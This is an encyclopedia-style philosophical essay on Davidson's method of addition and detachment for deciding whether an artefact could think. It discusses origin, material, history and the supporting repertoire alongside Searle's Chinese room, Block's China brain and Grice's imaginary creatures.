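# Davidson's method of addition and detachment for deciding whether an artefact could think

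## The question Davidson asked and the method he proposed

The method of addition and detachment is a way of finding out what thinking requires by imagining changes to a person and a computer. We remove a feature from the person and ask whether what remains is still a thinking creature, or give the computer something it lacks and ask whether it now thinks. Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher, proposed the method in 1990 in a short essay, "Representation and Interpretation", reprinted in his posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He wanted to know how closely an artefact (an object that people design and build, such as a computer or robot) would have to resemble a human being before it could have beliefs, desires and intentions.

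Lepore and Ludwig, two commentators on Davidson's work, trace his philosophy to interests in human agency and language, which began separately and later became intertwined. Davidson draws on both in his 1990 essay, where he asks what it takes to want something and act on that want, and what it takes to mean something by a word.

### The puzzle and the method

Davidson begins with the premise that a person is a physical object, every part of which obeys physical law. In principle, then, people could design and build an object that matches a natural person in every way. Such an object would reason, decide and act as people do, so an artefact could think.

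The conclusion is easy to reach because it covers only a perfect copy. Every actual artefact resembles people in some ways and differs from them in others. A waxwork looks like a person and a pocket calculator can do arithmetic, but neither thinks. Davidson therefore asks "how much like us must an artifact be, and in what ways". To guarantee thought, likeness "in every way" must include a past as well as a body, because Davidson later held that a newly made exact physical copy of a person would not yet have thoughts about ordinary things.

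Davidson leaves engineering obstacles aside. Perhaps only organic material can work as fast as a brain in so small a space, and perhaps reasoning needs analogue devices, which operate on continuously varying quantities instead of separate digits. He grants that either may be true but finds neither philosophically interesting.

Davidson names the method in the second paragraph (p. 87 of the reprint), where he says he plans to start with "what might be called the method of addition and detachment". He explains it with two questions. The first is what computers, "the most thoughtful objects we know", would have to gain before anyone could credit them with thoughts. The second is what a person could lose and still count as a thinking creature, and any feature a person could lack in this way is detachable.

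Davidson takes detachment first, under four numbered headings. The fourth is history, an object's past causal interactions with the things its thoughts are about. It fits the list a little oddly, because he introduces the list with the word "detachable" but concludes that history cannot be detached. He then turns to addition, which he calls much harder, and warns that he speaks only of the computers he knows about. Here he mainly demands a supporting repertoire, the large body of other beliefs, desires and concepts that any single thought requires.

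| Feature | Davidson's verdict | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Origin (birth, manufacture or accident) | Detachable | 87–88 |
| Building material | Detachable | 88 |
| Size and shape | Detachable, unless the difference does too much harm to communication | 88 |
| History | Not detachable | 88–89 |
| Supporting repertoire | A computer must gain a very large one | 89–90 |

All this takes up about three of the essay's thirteen pages, and Davidson presents it as only a start. He gives most of the verdicts a paragraph or two and does not argue that these are the only features worth testing.

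In the remaining ten pages, Davidson supposes that somebody has built a thinking device and asks whether knowing its design would reveal what it thinks. He answers that it would not. A builder who copied a real person molecule by molecule might know everything about the copy's chemistry and nerves and still have no idea what it believed. Knowing the device's program would not tell its designer either, because a program specifies the device's syntax (the formal shape of its symbols and the rules for handling them) but leaves open the semantics (how those symbols relate to the world through reference and truth). Davidson concludes that the only way to tell whether a device has beliefs and desires is to try to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's.

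### Four ideas that the verdicts rest on

Davidson had worked out the main supports of the essay elsewhere, and in 1990 he uses them mostly without their names.

Propositional attitudes are attitudes towards something that can be true or false. Someone at a bus stop may believe, fear or hope that the last bus has gone, and these are different attitudes towards the same proposition. A sensation such as a toothache has no such object. In "Rational Animals", an earlier essay, Davidson uses the word "thought" for all the propositional attitudes, so desires and intentions count as thoughts along with beliefs. A creature that had only sensations would not think in his sense.

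He also gives a sign by which to recognise talk of such attitudes, and illustrates it with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat, loses sight of it, and barks up an oak that happens to be the oldest tree in view. A man chasing the cat could believe that it went up that oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in view, because he might never have considered the trees' ages. So a report of his belief can change from true to false when we replace one description of the tree with another description of the same tree. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking which of the two beliefs the dog has, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that it has either. A thermostat raises a similar doubt. We may say it "thinks" the room is cold, but nothing in its workings would show whether it "thinks" that or "thinks" that a strip of metal has bent.

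Radical interpretation is Davidson's term for working out what a speaker means and believes from scratch, by watching the speaker's behaviour in a shared world. He modelled the phrase on "radical translation", W. V. O. Quine's term for translating a wholly unknown language by observing its speakers. If a new neighbour whose language nobody in the street knows utters the same few syllables whenever rain begins, after some weeks we can reasonably suppose that they mean it is raining. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* includes people in the supermarket queue, as well as those in the field, among the speakers we interpret.

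What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) gives the example of someone who points at the night sky and says, "That's a shooting star." She may mean that it is a star, and believe that some stars are small and cold. Or she may mean that it is a meteorite, and hold the usual belief that stars are large and hot. Further questions might settle this case, but others like it will remain, and each of her answers also needs interpreting. The interpreter has to make sense of the whole pattern of her talk, adjusting the meanings in one place and the beliefs in another. Davidson thinks that more than one overall reading may fit all the evidence. He doesn't see this as a failure, just as it isn't a failure that we can measure temperature on different scales.

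The interpreter has to start with charity, the assumption that the other person is largely consistent and largely right by the interpreter's own standards. In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe the interpreter as breaking the circle by holding belief constant and solving for meaning. They report that Davidson later divided charity into two principles. Under correspondence, the interpreter takes the speaker's beliefs to be mostly true, and so assumes that the neighbour can see the rain. Under coherence, the interpreter takes the speaker to be mostly rational. Davidson illustrates coherence with an example from geography. If we are certain that a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and she then says something that seems to put Tahiti west of Honolulu, we have probably misread her.

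Davidson thinks an interpreter has to apply the principle of charity, because a belief is the belief it is largely because of its logical relations to other beliefs. If someone appeared to accept that Honolulu was west of Tahiti and also east of it, and saw no problem, we would have no grounds for saying that she had beliefs about west and east at all. People can make mistakes, and even show a good deal of irrationality, as long as enough of their other beliefs are coherent for us to recognise the mistakes as mistakes. Davidson accepts that this makes the interpreter's own standards the measure of every mind. He says that finding our norms in another person is a product of interpretation, not an empirical discovery, since we had to assume most of the agreement before we could interpret her.

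The last idea is externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. In Davidson's example, if sightings of the moon, and nothing else, lead someone to accept a certain sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon", and the thought behind it is probably that the moon is there. He claims that thought and language as a whole must have a foundation in direct causal connections of this kind, though not every word needs one. People can learn to use the word "moon" without ever having seen the moon.

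Memory shows the same dependence. Davidson gives the example of a man who remembers drinking a pint of ale at lunch. For that to be a memory, the drinking must have caused the belief. A second man might be just as sure that he had a pint, and picture the glass just as vividly, but if he drank nothing, he does not remember it. The two men differ in what happened at lunch, and examining their present states of mind need not reveal the difference.

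Externalism and interpretation support each other. If thoughts get their subject matter from objects and events that other people can also observe, then an interpreter who watches a speaker among those objects has the right evidence. Davidson makes a much bolder claim when he writes that "what we could not interpret is not thought". A reader could agree that we discover thoughts by interpreting behaviour, and that their content depends on the world, and still suppose that there might be minds no human could interpret. Davidson rules that out by taking thoughts to be, by nature, states that we are equipped to interpret. His verdict on size and shape depends on this premise, because on his account a strange body counts against thought only by getting in the way of communication.

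### "Turing's Test" and "The Material Mind"

"Representation and Interpretation" first appeared in *Modelling the Mind*, which W. H. Newton-Smith and K. V. Wilkes edited for Oxford University Press. It immediately follows another essay by Davidson, "Turing's Test", which criticises Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by its typed answers. Both essays treat origin and material as irrelevant, and make thought depend on a suitable body and history. In "Turing's Test", Davidson also admits that it is unclear how much like a person an object must be to have thoughts, and suggests that thoughtfulness is best seen as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child. "Representation and Interpretation" opens with the same question of how much like a person the object must be. Davidson's method breaks this question into parts, but a bare list of which features can and cannot be removed makes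 the answer look more clear-cut than he thought it was.

Davidson's older paper "The Material Mind", delivered at a congress in Bucharest in 1971 and published in 1973, covers similar ground. Davidson imagines that science has come to understand the brain completely, and that somebody has used this knowledge to build a man out of water and other cheap materials. He calls the result Art. Art has the shape of a man and is made of the same stuff. He bleeds, blinks at bright lights, and seems to answer questions, and no amount of prodding or conversation would reveal that he is artificial.

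The paper partly anticipates the 1990 essay. Davidson says that the argument does not depend essentially on Art's being artificial, and that to decide whether Art has a psychology we must stop thinking of him as a machine we have built and judge him as we would a man. He also warns against assuming that circuits which process information for us, the builders, must be processing information for Art. He returns to this warning in 1990, when he separates what a system represents from what it knows. The paper's main conclusion, that a complete physics of Art would not tell us what he believes, also occupies the last ten pages of the later essay.

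Davidson's discussion of Art does not use the method of addition and detachment. Because Art has everything a human body has, his case cannot show which likenesses matter and which could be removed. When Davidson does mention differences from humans, he is more cautious than he later became. He writes, "Any important difference under the skin might make us hesitate." His example is a radio receiver through which another person controls Art's movements. He could still have cited this difference in 1990, since it concerns who is acting. But he also mentions the rods and cones in Art's eyes, and says it is important that Art is made like a man. By 1990 he was willing to drop the requirement of similar material. In "Rational Animals", which came between the two, he declined to decide whether their origin is all that prevents computers from being rational.

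Davidson's 1973 discussion also leaves out Art's history. He says we could find out whether Art believes that Beethoven died in Vienna by watching Art's movements and interpreting them as we would a man's. He does not ask how Art, newly out of the laboratory, could have heard of Beethoven.

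## What a detachment proves and what an addition proves

Davidson does not spell out the logic of his method, but it is simple. To detach a feature, such as a human birth, we describe a creature that could exist and think without it. If we succeed, the feature is not necessary for thought. An addition instead claims that a feature is necessary, so that nothing could think without it.

- Detachment of F: possibly (T and not-F)
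- Addition of G: not possibly (T and not-G)

Detachment and addition therefore both test whether there could be a thinker without a given feature. If there could, the feature is detachable; otherwise, any computer that lacks it must gain it to think. This helps explain why history appears among the detachable features even though Davidson refuses to detach it. His refusal is in effect an addition, since he says an artefact cannot have thoughts "unless it can learn and has learned" from its dealings with the world.

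A single good case is enough for a detachment. If one silicon thinker is possible, thought does not require flesh, however many thinkers are made of flesh. An addition is a claim about every possible thinker, so no single case could establish it. A pocket calculator has no desires and does not think, but this does not show that thought requires desires, because the calculator also lacks many things that thought does not require. Davidson therefore has to give a general argument for each addition. In the case of chess, he argues that nothing could want to win without wanting and understanding a good deal else. The strength of that argument does not depend on whether anyone has ever built a chess computer.

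The word "possibly" also has a limited meaning here. Davidson says that thought is indifferent to its material "in principle", but he allows that perhaps only the materials in our own bodies can work as they do. He means that nothing in the idea of thought rules out a silicon thinker, though the laws of nature still might. A successful detachment therefore does not show that anyone could build the artefact.

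Neither half of the method identifies a set of features that is enough for thought. A car needs an engine and wheels, but an engine and four wheels on a garage floor are not a car. In the same way, the features we add may all be necessary for thought without together being enough. Detachment shows that if a person still thinks without F, whatever remains of her must be enough. But what remains is everything else about her, which nobody has fully listed, so we don't learn which parts of it matter.

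Davidson's wording hides this limit. He asks what we must add to computers "to insure that they are capable of thought", which calls for a sufficient condition. But he answers with a necessary one, the supporting repertoire, and never says that a computer with the repertoire would think. The only likeness to a person that he treats as sufficient is the complete likeness he starts from, which cannot help us sort the important likenesses from the rest. He concludes, with suitable modesty, only that there is "no certain reason in principle" why an artefact could not think.

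### Removing two features together

Davidson mostly considers features one at a time, but we can't add up the results. For example, a blind person can perceive a cup by picking it up, and someone who had lost the sense of touch could perceive it by looking. Neither sense is necessary for perceiving objects, but it does not follow that a creature could perceive objects with neither.

Such a creature might still hear a ringing or smell coffee. It is much less clear that it would perceive a bell or a cup as a thing with a size and a place, which is still there when the ringing stops. If we take away hearing, smell and taste as well, it perceives nothing. At some point in these removals the creature stops perceiving objects, although a person could lose any one of these senses and still perceive them.

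Thought might require at least one of two features, F and G, without requiring either in particular. In the notation, "possibly (T and not-F)" and "possibly (T and not-G)" are then both true, while "possibly (T and not-F and not-G)" is false. If we only remove one feature at a time, we cannot tell whether the two contribute nothing to thought or can substitute for each other.

A similar problem arises in ethics. On the additive model of reasons, whether we ought to do something depends on the weighted sum of the reasons for and against. Keeling argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that the model can accommodate cases where either of two factors is enough, or cases where both are needed, but not both kinds together. The parallel is loose because Davidson does not give his features weights, but in both subjects it is a mistake to assume that each factor contributes separately.

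This matters because real computers differ from people in many ways at once, including having no parents, living tissue or face. Davidson's imagined cases usually change less. The accidental double in the swamp has a strange origin but a human body. When Davidson imagines discovering that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is made of silicon chips, he imagines someone who looks and talks exactly like the Dennett he knows.

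A defender of Davidson can close part of the gap by appealing to his reasons for dismissing material and origin. Davidson dismisses material on the condition that silicon could "perform in the same ways" as flesh. He dismisses origin because it affects only whether we should call the object a person, which he regards as a question about words. Neither reason depends on the other feature being present, so both features can be dismissed at once. If a manufactured body of flesh could think, and so could a silicon body that came about naturally, then a manufactured silicon body should raise no new objection.

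Davidson lets size and shape go only as long as enough communication survives, so they are harder to combine with other losses. We could probably learn a good deal about what a thinker felt and intended if it had a voice but no face or limbs, or a face and limbs but no way to speak or write. An object with no voice, face or limbs might give us nothing to interpret, and Davidson holds that what we could not interpret is not thought. So, as with sight and touch, a thinker may be able to do without a voice or without an expressive body, but perhaps not without both.

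### Which missing feature is to blame

When a computer fails to think, we cannot tell from the failure which missing feature is responsible. If a torch has both a flat battery and a broken bulb, replacing only the bulb will not make it light, and someone who tries this may wrongly conclude that the old bulb was fine.

Davidson's flight computer lacks several things that knowledge might require, so the example doesn't show which of them matters. The computer can report that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30 in the morning. Davidson says it doesn't know this, because it lacks such basic knowledge as what a flight is, where Turin is and that Tuesday is a day of the week. But the computer also has no desires and has never had any dealings with an aeroplane. Either of these might have been enough to stop it from knowing anything about flights, even if someone had filled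 its memory with facts about Italy.

In "Turing's Test", Davidson describes a different computer, with sensors that make it respond "That's a dog" when a dog is in range. He says this computer cannot mean dog by the word because it has never experienced a dog. The two computers share most of their shortcomings, but he blames the first one's failure on a lack of other knowledge and this one's on a lack of past experience. Both explanations may be right, because an object can fail to think for several reasons. But he could not have learned either one just by observing that the computer does not think.

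Trying one addition at a time does not solve the problem, because if thought requires both a history and a supporting repertoire, adding either alone will appear to achieve nothing. An experimenter would want to test every combination, but in a thought experiment we have to supply the result of each test ourselves.

What we need to add also depends on where we start. Davidson limits his question to computers "as they now exist". Suppose N is everything thought requires and C is everything a particular computer already has. The additions are then whatever is in N but not in C. If Davidson is right about thought, N stays the same, while C changes whenever somebody builds a different computer.

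Davidson's claim that computers lack the supporting repertoire is about the machines of 1990, while his claim that thought requires such a repertoire applies at any time. If a later computer had the repertoire, that would not count against the claim about thought, and we would just have one fewer thing to add to the computer. Refuting the claim about thought would require an example of a thinker without the repertoire, and we would first have to agree that it was a thinker.

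### What guides the verdicts

That agreement is hard to get, because describing an imagined creature as thinking or unthinking begs the question. We have to describe it in other terms and then judge whether it thinks, which requires a criterion of thought, even if we have never put that criterion into words.

Davidson's method can be accused of circularity. Suppose I judge whether creatures think by what they do and say. If I imagine a silicon creature that behaves just like my neighbour, I will conclude that it thinks, and so that material is detachable. If you believe only living tissue can think, you will conclude that the same creature merely imitates thinking, and add living tissue to the list of requirements. Each of us ends with the criterion we started with, so on this view the method shows only what its user already believed about what thought requires.

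Davidson's treatment of the swamp double gives the charge some support. Under the heading of origin, he says it would be hard to say why the double would not have thoughts and feelings. In the next sentence, in brackets, he says it would not have them, because it has no history. The double is the same in both sentences, but in the first he considers only its origin and physical makeup, and in the second he also applies a principle about history, which decides the case.

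Even if the charge is right, the method can teach us something. Most English speakers can tell that "the red big balloon" sounds wrong, though few could state the rule about the order of adjectives. Their judgements about examples help us work out the rule. Someone who thinks about silicon neighbours and accidental doubles might similarly discover that she cares about behaviour much more than she supposed, or that two of her convictions conflict. But her discoveries would be about her own idea of thought, and would give a person with a different idea no reason to change it.

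Davidson's best reply is that his criterion comes from his theory of radical interpretation, with its principle of charity. He developed that theory by asking how we understand one another, and nothing in it depends on what we would say about imagined cases involving silicon or swamps. If the theory is right, we can use it to decide those cases, just as we might use a theory of bridges to decide whether an imagined bridge would stand. The theory also gives us a reason to disregard what an artefact is made of, because an interpreter does not need to know what is inside a speaker's skull.

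This answers the charge of circularity well, but it changes the method's purpose. The imagined cases now apply the theory of interpretation, so they can't also be evidence for it. Someone who rejects the theory can reject the verdicts too. Davidson needs not only an account of how we understand one another but also his bolder claim that there could be no thought that we couldn't interpret.

We also can't reach every verdict from the practice of interpretation alone. An interpreter who met the swamp double for the first time would probably find it easy to understand, and would have no reason to suspect that it had only just come into existence. Davidson also needs externalism to conclude that it has no thoughts. There are independent arguments for externalism too, but they are separate from the observation that we learn what people think by interpreting them.

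Davidson had met a similar charge before. In "Problems in the Explanation of Action", the next essay in *Problems of Rationality*, he quotes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's comment on his claim that psychological explanations are irreducibly different from those of physics. Smart found the argument congenial but thought its opponents might detect "a sort of circularity" in it. He added that philosophy has no real knock-down arguments, and that we have to fall back somewhere on relative plausibility. Davidson says he agreed at the time and has since become even more convinced. The same attitude suits the method of addition and detachment, though he was not discussing it there. We can ask whether his theory and his verdicts together are more plausible than the alternatives, without expecting the verdicts to persuade someone who starts from different assumptions.

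### Whether thought is something added

The word "addition" suggests that we could start with a simpler mind, or no mind at all, and add what is missing without changing what is already there. Philosophers have disagreed about whether human reason is an addition of this kind. McLear (2022) asks whether rationality is a capacity like others, or one that radically changes how all of a person's capacities function.

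Matthew Boyle criticises the first of these views in *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016). He defines an additive theory as one that first explains what it is to perceive and to desire, without mentioning any ability to reflect on reasons. It then adds rational thought as an independent capacity that monitors and regulates what we believe because of our perceptions and what we do because of our desires. On such a theory, my hunger could be just like a dog's, except that I can also ask myself whether to eat.

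Boyle raises two difficulties in the 2012 version of the paper, and compares both with classic problems for Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. He calls the first the Interaction Problem. Descartes had to explain how an immaterial mind could affect a body, and the additive theorist has to explain how perception and desire can interact with reason in the right way when they are by nature independent of it. If I see that the street is wet and conclude that it has rained, what I see seems to give me a reason, rather than being just an event inside me to which my faculty of reason must then respond.

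The Unity Problem is about who perceives and wants. If my reason oversees the life of an animal that could have had the same perceptions and desires without it, I need to explain why I am entitled to say "I am hungry" rather than "it is hungry". Boyle prefers a "transformative" account, in which being rational changes the character of our perceptions and desires themselves.

Davidson's account of what added facts would do in a computer is not additive, although he sometimes writes as if it were. He says, for example, that it would be easy enough to add the missing facts about Turin and Tuesdays to the flight computer's memory. But suppose that we enter the sentence "Turin is in Italy" into an empty computer. Davidson says that the computer still has no beliefs, whereas on an additive account it might now have one, and we could go on to give it a second. For Davidson, the information is represented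 in the system, but we cannot interpret the system as having that information until it contains much of the basic information that people have. If it ever reaches that point and meets the other requirements, the entry may then express a belief, although it was not one when we typed it in.

The same is true of desire. Boyle's opponents want to explain desire first and bring in reasons afterwards. Davidson counts desires as thoughts and holds that a creature needs many desires and beliefs to have even one, so he cannot start with a creature that has a few simple desires and then give it the ability to reason about them. Here he is much closer to Boyle than the name of his method suggests.

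A transformative view also makes detachment harder. To detach a feature, we imagine a person without it and suppose that the rest of her stays the same. This causes little trouble when the feature is her origin. But if we detach her ability to reason and then ask whether she still has desires, any that remain may not be the ones she had before. The same difficulty could arise with emotion, or with any other capacity that might shape the rest of her mind.

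*Transformative Theories of Rationality* objects to the transformative view. It argues that, on that view, if other animals do not perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, they do not perceive at all, which would be hard to believe of a cat watching a sparrow. The objection threatens Boyle more than Davidson, who can allow that the cat sees the sparrow. He would deny that the cat sees *that* there is a sparrow in the bush, because on his account seeing that something is so involves believing it. He needs to claim only that belief is not an extra layer on top of simpler beliefs, which leaves open how much human and animal perception have in common.

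Boyle's later work also mixes the two approaches. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, points out that Boyle treats a basic kind of self-awareness as essential to the human mind but the capacity for reflection as a further accomplishment. Roessler questions whether these fit together. If they do, some mental capacities may be additions in the ordinary sense while others change everything around them. We can't use Davidson's method to tell which kind a capacity is, so we would have to argue about each one separately.

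Davidson warns against one way of misunderstanding additions. In "Problems in the Explanation of Action", he takes up Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what we must add to the event of my arm going up to make it my raising my arm. Davidson answers that we need to add nothing to the event. Further conditions must hold, since an arm can go up without its owner raising it, but meeting them only allows for "an addition to the description we give of the event". Nobody thinks we have to add something to a tree to make it an oak, he says, because some trees just are oaks.

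Davidson supports this answer with a regress argument. If my arm's going up counted as my action only because of an earlier act of making it go up, that act would need another before it, and so on without end. Saying that I must first try to raise my arm doesn't help, because trying is also something I do. He admits that I sometimes raise an arm by doing something else. If my left arm is paralysed, I can raise it with a rope and pulley by pulling with my right. But he thinks I perform only one action here, pulling the rope, which we can also describe as raising my left arm.

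We can similarly ask what we would have to add to a computer's movement of a pawn to make it a move in a game of chess. If we follow Davidson's answer about the arm, the computer would need to be moving the pawn for a reason, and we should not look for an extra event inside it that turns the movement into an action. Whether the computer has reasons depends on a great deal besides that one movement.

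The comparison works better for some additions than for others. Davidson's remark is about events, whereas the 1990 essay is about what an object needs in order to think. A computer could not gain an enormous supporting repertoire without changing physically, so we would have to add something to the object, even if no single component turned the computer's contents into thoughts. But two computers could be physically identical today even though only one had ever had dealings with dogs, so inspecting their present parts need not reveal this difference in their histories.

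### Grice's creatures

The philosopher of language Paul Grice (1913–1988) had already proposed a more gradual way to use imaginary additions. In "Method in Philosophical Psychology" (1975), he suggests constructing a sequence of imaginary creatures, which he calls pirots, starting with simple ones and making them more complex. At each stage, we work out which psychological concepts apply to them. We then compare the results with the concepts we apply to real creatures of a similar kind. If they do not match, we "go back to the drawing-board" and extend or correct the design.

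*Creature construction approach to philosophical psychology, after Grice (1974)* describes the approach's main purpose as justifying psychological terms such as "belief" and "desire" by showing what kind of creature would give them a use. Suppose that one pirot can only move away from heat, while another can remember where the heat was and choose between two ways round it. We might need the concept of memory to explain what the second pirot does, but not what the first does. Because we designed both, we know exactly how they differ. Davidson's comparison of a person with a 1990 computer is not controlled in this way, because the two differ in so many ways at once.

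Grice's verdicts also depend on an existing understanding of minds, because he tests his constructions against the psychological concepts we already use. But he expects to revise the design when it fits those concepts badly, and he does not try to settle what thought requires with a single imagined case.

Grice and Davidson differ more deeply over creatures of intermediate complexity. Grice says he is impressed by how richer and poorer sets of psychological concepts apply to creatures of different complexity, and he wants one procedure that respects this continuity. In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson describes a system that merely represents information and a system that has beliefs, with almost nothing in between. Yet in "Turing's Test" he had suggested that thoughtfulness comes by degrees, as it does in a growing child. If so, he needs an account of a child who has only part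 of the supporting repertoire, and a method for deciding only whether a creature thinks will not supply one.

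## Origin, material, size and shape

Davidson first considers origin. Someone strict about kinds of object may refuse to call an artefact a person, but in "Representation and Interpretation" he treats this as a question about words. A jeweller may likewise reserve the word "natural" for pearls that formed without human help, though a cultured pearl has the same lustre.

Davidson adds in brackets that many people believe a divine designer created everything. If they are right, everything is an artefact, including the family next door, yet believers still regard their neighbours as persons. This remark goes further than Davidson needs. If being designed does not stop believers from calling their neighbours persons, then artefacts may qualify as persons as well as have thoughts. A believer could answer that God gives people souls and an engineer cannot give one to a robot. But then the robot's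 lack of a soul would count against it, not the fact that somebody designed it.

In "Turing's Test", Davidson imagines learning that his best friend had hatched from an egg, or that the friend's conception had required three creatures of different sexes. He says this would probably not change his opinion that the friend could think. Together with the accidental double in the swamp, these cases cover most of the ways an origin could be strange.

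Alan Turing came close to treating origin as relevant. He wanted to let engineers use any technique, but worried that they might rear a complete human being from a single skin cell, which he did not want to count as constructing a thinking machine. Davidson thinks Turing should also have worried that engineers might copy the circuitry of a person's nervous system into a digital computer without any insight into why the result had thoughts, or what passed for them. Both worries are about how much credit the engineers deserve. A person grown from a skin cell could think just as well even if the engineers had learned nothing from the process.

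### Silicon, orange juice and what "perform" means

Davidson holds that being made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice would make no difference to our thoughts if those materials could perform in the same ways as the materials in our bodies. The claim doesn't require that either material can actually do this. Similarly, a bridge can be made of anything strong enough to carry the traffic, even if steel turns out to be the only suitable material available.

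Davidson grants that thought is independent of origin, material, size and shape only in principle, and in "Turing's Test" he says we have good reason to believe that only creatures with a certain biological make-up actually think. But if he discovered that a friend of many years was made of silicon, he would change his mind about what a person can be made of rather than conclude that the friend had never been a person.

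A critic therefore has to argue either that no other material could perform in the same ways, or that an object could perform in the same ways and still not think. Both arguments depend on what "perform" includes, which Davidson doesn't explain.

The American philosopher John Searle uses the word in a demanding sense. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching some of the symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in questions and he passes back symbols. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has run a program but still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

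Davidson agrees with Searle that a program fixes only the formal shape of symbols, not their meaning. Beyond a program, Davidson mainly requires dealings with the world and a great many other thoughts, while Searle requires the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever in the chemistry and physics of brains produces understanding. Searle points out that a computer can be built from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and says that these, like wind and water pipes, are "the wrong kind of stuff" to have thoughts about anything.

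Searle nonetheless leaves open whether material is detachable. He allows that Martians might think with brains made of something else, and calls this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. He also says that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think. So he and Davidson both accept that origin doesn't matter, and that some material other than ours might do.

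Searle and Davidson disagree about whether looking inside an object could overturn a successful interpretation of it. Searle imagines himself inside a robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives come from the robot's television camera, and some he sends out move its arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He grants that if a robot behaved like a human being over a large range of situations, it would be rational, even irresistible, to credit it with thoughts, provided we knew nothing more about it. But if we then found him inside with his rule book, he thinks we should stop crediting the robot with thoughts. Davidson says that finding silicon chips inside Daniel Dennett would not make him revise his view of Dennett's mind.

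Davidson does accept that it would matter if we discovered a person reading the questions and typing answers into the machine's circuits, because that person would be doing the thinking. Searle's man in the robot differs from such a person because he contributes no opinions. In one of the stories in Searle's paper, a customer storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger has been burned to a crisp. If somebody asks in Chinese whether the customer ate it, the man in the room produces the right symbols without knowing that the question is about a hamburger, so the answer doesn't express a thought of his. If it expresses anyone's thought, the thinker must be either whoever wrote the rules or the whole system that includes the man.

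Searle denies that the whole system understands Chinese, because he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head without understanding Chinese, and the system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him. Davidson would agree about a machine that only exchanges typed messages, since he holds that the programmer may have supplied all the meaning. But if a robot had learned about hamburgers by dealing with them and had the other beliefs and desires that thought requires, Davidson would have to say that the robot thinks and that the man following the rules is one of its parts.

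The comparison with photosynthesis also raises a difficulty for Searle. We can test whether a strange plant makes sugar without knowing anything about its chemistry, because we can recognise sugar independently. Searle offers no such test for understanding. He relies on his own case, where he can tell that he understands English and not Chinese, and says that a science of the mind has to presuppose that other minds are real and knowable. If Martians landed, we would first have to decide whether they understood things, presumably by talking to them and watching what they did. Only then could we decide whether the stuff in their heads had the right causal powers. This supports Davidson's account of how we find out about minds, but it doesn't refute Searle's claim about what produces them.

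Davidson's claim that material is detachable faces a difficulty, because it depends on what it means to perform in the same ways as the brain. Searle describes a man who opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes according to a program. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the right Chinese answers come out at the far end. With a suitable body, this system might perform in the same ways as the brain if that means producing the same conduct in the same surroundings. But if it means doing everything that brain tissue does, down to the chemistry, then only brain tissue qualifies and Davidson's claim tells us almost nothing. He needs the first meaning or something close to it, because an interpreter sees only conduct and surroundings.

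### Minds with other minds inside them

In Davidson's last example under this heading, we learn that each of us contains billions of intelligent creatures, too small for anyone to have detected before, whose actions add up to ours. He says this discovery would not affect his estimate of people's thoughts, emotions and actions, and notes that the example has troubled some philosophers.

Ned Block, an American philosopher of mind, had published the best-known cases of this kind in 1978. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, he argued against the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so that pain, for instance, is the state that typically results from injury and leads to worry and complaint. He imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. On the wall is a card with a letter on it, and the nerves from the sense organs switch on lights.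 Each man has one task, set by a rule. When the card reads "G" and a particular light comes on, for example, one man presses a button to send a signal to the muscles and changes the card to "M". Together, their rules cover every combination of state and input that would describe you, so the body behaves as you would.

In a second version, the population of China, then about a billion, replaces the little men. Each citizen has a two-way radio, satellites display the letters, and the nation runs an artificial body for an hour. Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt about whether such a system has any mental states, and especially about whether it feels anything.

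Davidson seems to say the opposite, but Block has another story that is much closer to Davidson's. In a distant part of the universe live people smaller than our elementary particles. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and fly them to imitate the behaviour of our matter. After a few years of breathing this "oxygen" and eating plants made of this "carbon", a colonist from Earth will be made mostly of tiny people in ships. Block thinks the colonist would be no less able to think or feel pain, because the synapses would work exactly as before.

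Davidson's creatures are also smaller than anything yet detected, so as far as we know the nerve cells still work as usual. Block can agree with Davidson about them. The two disagree about the hollow head, in which the brain's nerve cells are gone and only the pattern of inputs, states and outputs remains. Davidson doesn't discuss that case, but given his reasons for dismissing material, he would probably have to accept that such a system could have beliefs if its behaviour and history were suitable.

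Block also exposes a weakness in the way Davidson presents his examples. If X-rays revealed that your own head was full of trained fleas, each following one simple rule, you might say that a head full of fleas doesn't rule out experiences, since you obviously have them. Block compares this to asking a man who doubts that God exists what he would say if he turned out to be God. Someone who is sure that he has experiences but doubts that flea-heads do also doubts that he is a flea-head.

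In the examples of Dennett's silicon chips and the friend of many years, we already take the people to be thinkers. So when Davidson asks us to imagine discovering something surprising about their insides, we naturally revise our view of what thinkers are made of. A doubter can reply that we will never make such a discovery.

### Feeling

Block's doubt is mainly about what he calls qualitative states, such as the way a pain feels. Davidson does not separate these from thoughts in his examples. He says that discovering silicon chips in Dennett would not change his view of Dennett's feelings, mental powers or intentions.

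His conclusions are narrower. He writes that origin is detachable "so far as cognitive and conative matters are concerned", which covers believing and wanting but doesn't clearly cover feeling. He lists thinking, hoping, desiring, intending and acting as things an artefact might be able to do, but not feeling. He doesn't comment on the difference, which may be only a matter of phrasing.

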